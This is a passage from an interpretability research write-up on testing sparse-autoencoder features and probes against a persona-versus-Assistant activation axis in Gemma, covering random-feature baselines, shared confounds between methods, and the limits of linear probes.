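Danilov and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from features to labels. They had found 11 Narrative features that make writing more vivid when added and more like the Assistant's when subtracted. This finding depended on using a language model to assess the steered text, so they looked for the same opposition in the activations.

The researchers wrote 40 neutral prompts that someone could plausibly address to an assistant or to one of the four personas. Gemma answered each prompt twice, once without a system prompt and once as a persona. Without using the features, the researchers then computed the difference of means between the two sets of responses at every layer, which gave them an axis pointing from the Assistant towards the personas.

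Next, they took a separate set of prompts with persona instructions, steered with each feature in both directions, and measured how far the activations moved along the axis in later layers. They steered much more weakly than in the original search, to keep the activations closer to their normal range.

A feature can move activations along the axis merely because its direction happens to resemble it. To estimate this effect, the researchers steered with 40 random SAE features and fitted a line that predicted each feature's shift from its cosine similarity to the axis. They then measured how far each Narrative feature exceeded the prediction:

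z = (observed shift − predicted shift) / standard deviation among random features

Suppose a Narrative feature shifts the activations by 6.5 units, and random features that resemble the axis just as closely shift them by 4 units on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Then z is (6.5 − 4) / 1 = 2.5. Without this correction, the researchers would have attributed all 6.5 units to the feature's effect on later layers.

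All 11 features moved the model towards the personas when added and towards the Assistant when subtracted, with z between 1.0 and 3.7 at the layer where each had its largest effect. A z of 1.0 is not unusual, since roughly one in six random features would exceed it if their shifts followed a normal distribution. Choosing the best layer for each feature also inflates the z values. The reported p-values (below 10⁻⁶ at most layers) show that the shifts were consistent across the 40 prompts, not that they were unusual among features.

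One exception was feature 2368. When the researchers added it at layer 9, it moved activations in the wrong direction until layer 21. They also tested four Assistant-inducing features that make writing more literary when subtracted, which should have moved the model towards the Assistant. Feature 2439, which makes the model offer reassurance, clearly did so (z = −3.4). But feature 220, which makes personas describe themselves in terms related to AI, moved it towards the personas (z = 2.6). Its direction resembles that of a Narrative feature (cosine similarity 0.48), so the researchers suspect that it mixes an aspect of the Assistant's identity with roleplay. Comparing the feature with the axis therefore showed that the name they had given it, based on its effects on text, was incomplete.

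The axis is only partly independent of the original search. Its prompts are new, but they assign the same four personas, who often write in a theatrical style, with stage directions and descriptions of their surroundings. The axis could therefore measure vividness as much as the difference between speakers. If it does, Narrative features would naturally move activations along it. This group includes the two features that the researchers connect with Immersive Simulation Mode, so the same problem affects them. A stricter test would build the axis from new personas who speak as plainly as the Assistant.

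### Why agreement can be misleading

When two methods agree, the obvious explanation is that both have found the same concept in the model. But they may also have made the same mistake. In the example of 1,000 conversations, suppose that 250 contain the word "policy", that neither method ever flags a conversation without it, and that the two methods are otherwise unrelated. The probe flags 200 of the 250 and the feature flags 150, so the expected overlap is

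250 × (200/250) × (150/250) = 120

This exactly matches the observed overlap. Two methods could therefore have a kappa of 0.62 even if all they share is a sensitivity to one word. Researchers who suspect a particular cue can calculate the overlap separately for conversations with and without it.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a shared confound in one of their datasets, which contained texts by people and by ChatGPT. A single feature distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. In this dataset, ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and people's more often ended in a space. An ordinary probe trained on the same data was also most active on punctuation, so its agreement with the feature came from a flaw in the dataset.

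Using an SAE does not remove this risk, and its objective may favour simple cues. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* gives a mathematical argument based on an activation with two parts: a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and the reasoning itself, which varies from passage to passage and is spread over many dimensions. Keeping the cue adds little to the sparsity penalty, while keeping the many small components of the reasoning adds a lot. An SAE could similarly keep a persona's catchphrase and lose the rest of the persona. A probe trained on that persona's replies would also learn the catchphrase if the catchphrase separated the classes well.

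A different kind of error can occur when both methods use the same layer and tokens, because both can miss the same thing. Danilov and colleagues found few features for a persona's tone or subject at layer 9 and many more at layer 17. A probe and a dictionary that both used layer 9 might both show two personas as almost the same because the model had not yet computed the difference. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods use different layers, when different people or models wrote their texts, and when a third test measures the model's behaviour.

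Probes, differences of means and SAEs all rely on the assumption of linearity, that concepts are directions whose contributions add up. Changing the data and the layer does not remove this assumption. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tested a related one, that a text's meaning corresponds to the set of features active on it. This assumption held for artificial data in a small model. But when the researchers changed the meaning of natural texts in controlled ways, the changes in the active features did not match the changes in meaning that people would recognise.

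A role concept could be invisible to both methods for this reason. Suppose one entry of an activation is 1 if a message has a user tag, and another is 1 if it is written in a user's style. A message that imitates another role has a mismatch, so its activation is (1, 0) or (0, 1), while an honest message has (1, 1) or (0, 0). A linear probe for mismatches would need weights w₁ and w₂ and an offset b that satisfy

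w₁ + b > 0, w₂ + b > 0, b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b must be greater than −b. Since b is negative, −b is positive, which contradicts the last condition, so no linear probe can do the task. An SAE with one feature for the tag and one for the style would reconstruct all four activations perfectly, so training would not push it to learn a feature for the mismatch. The researcher might conclude from both results that the model cannot detect imitation, although a later layer could easily compare the two entries. A small neural network trained as a probe could find the mismatch, but the researcher would need a control task to show that it had not memorised the labels.
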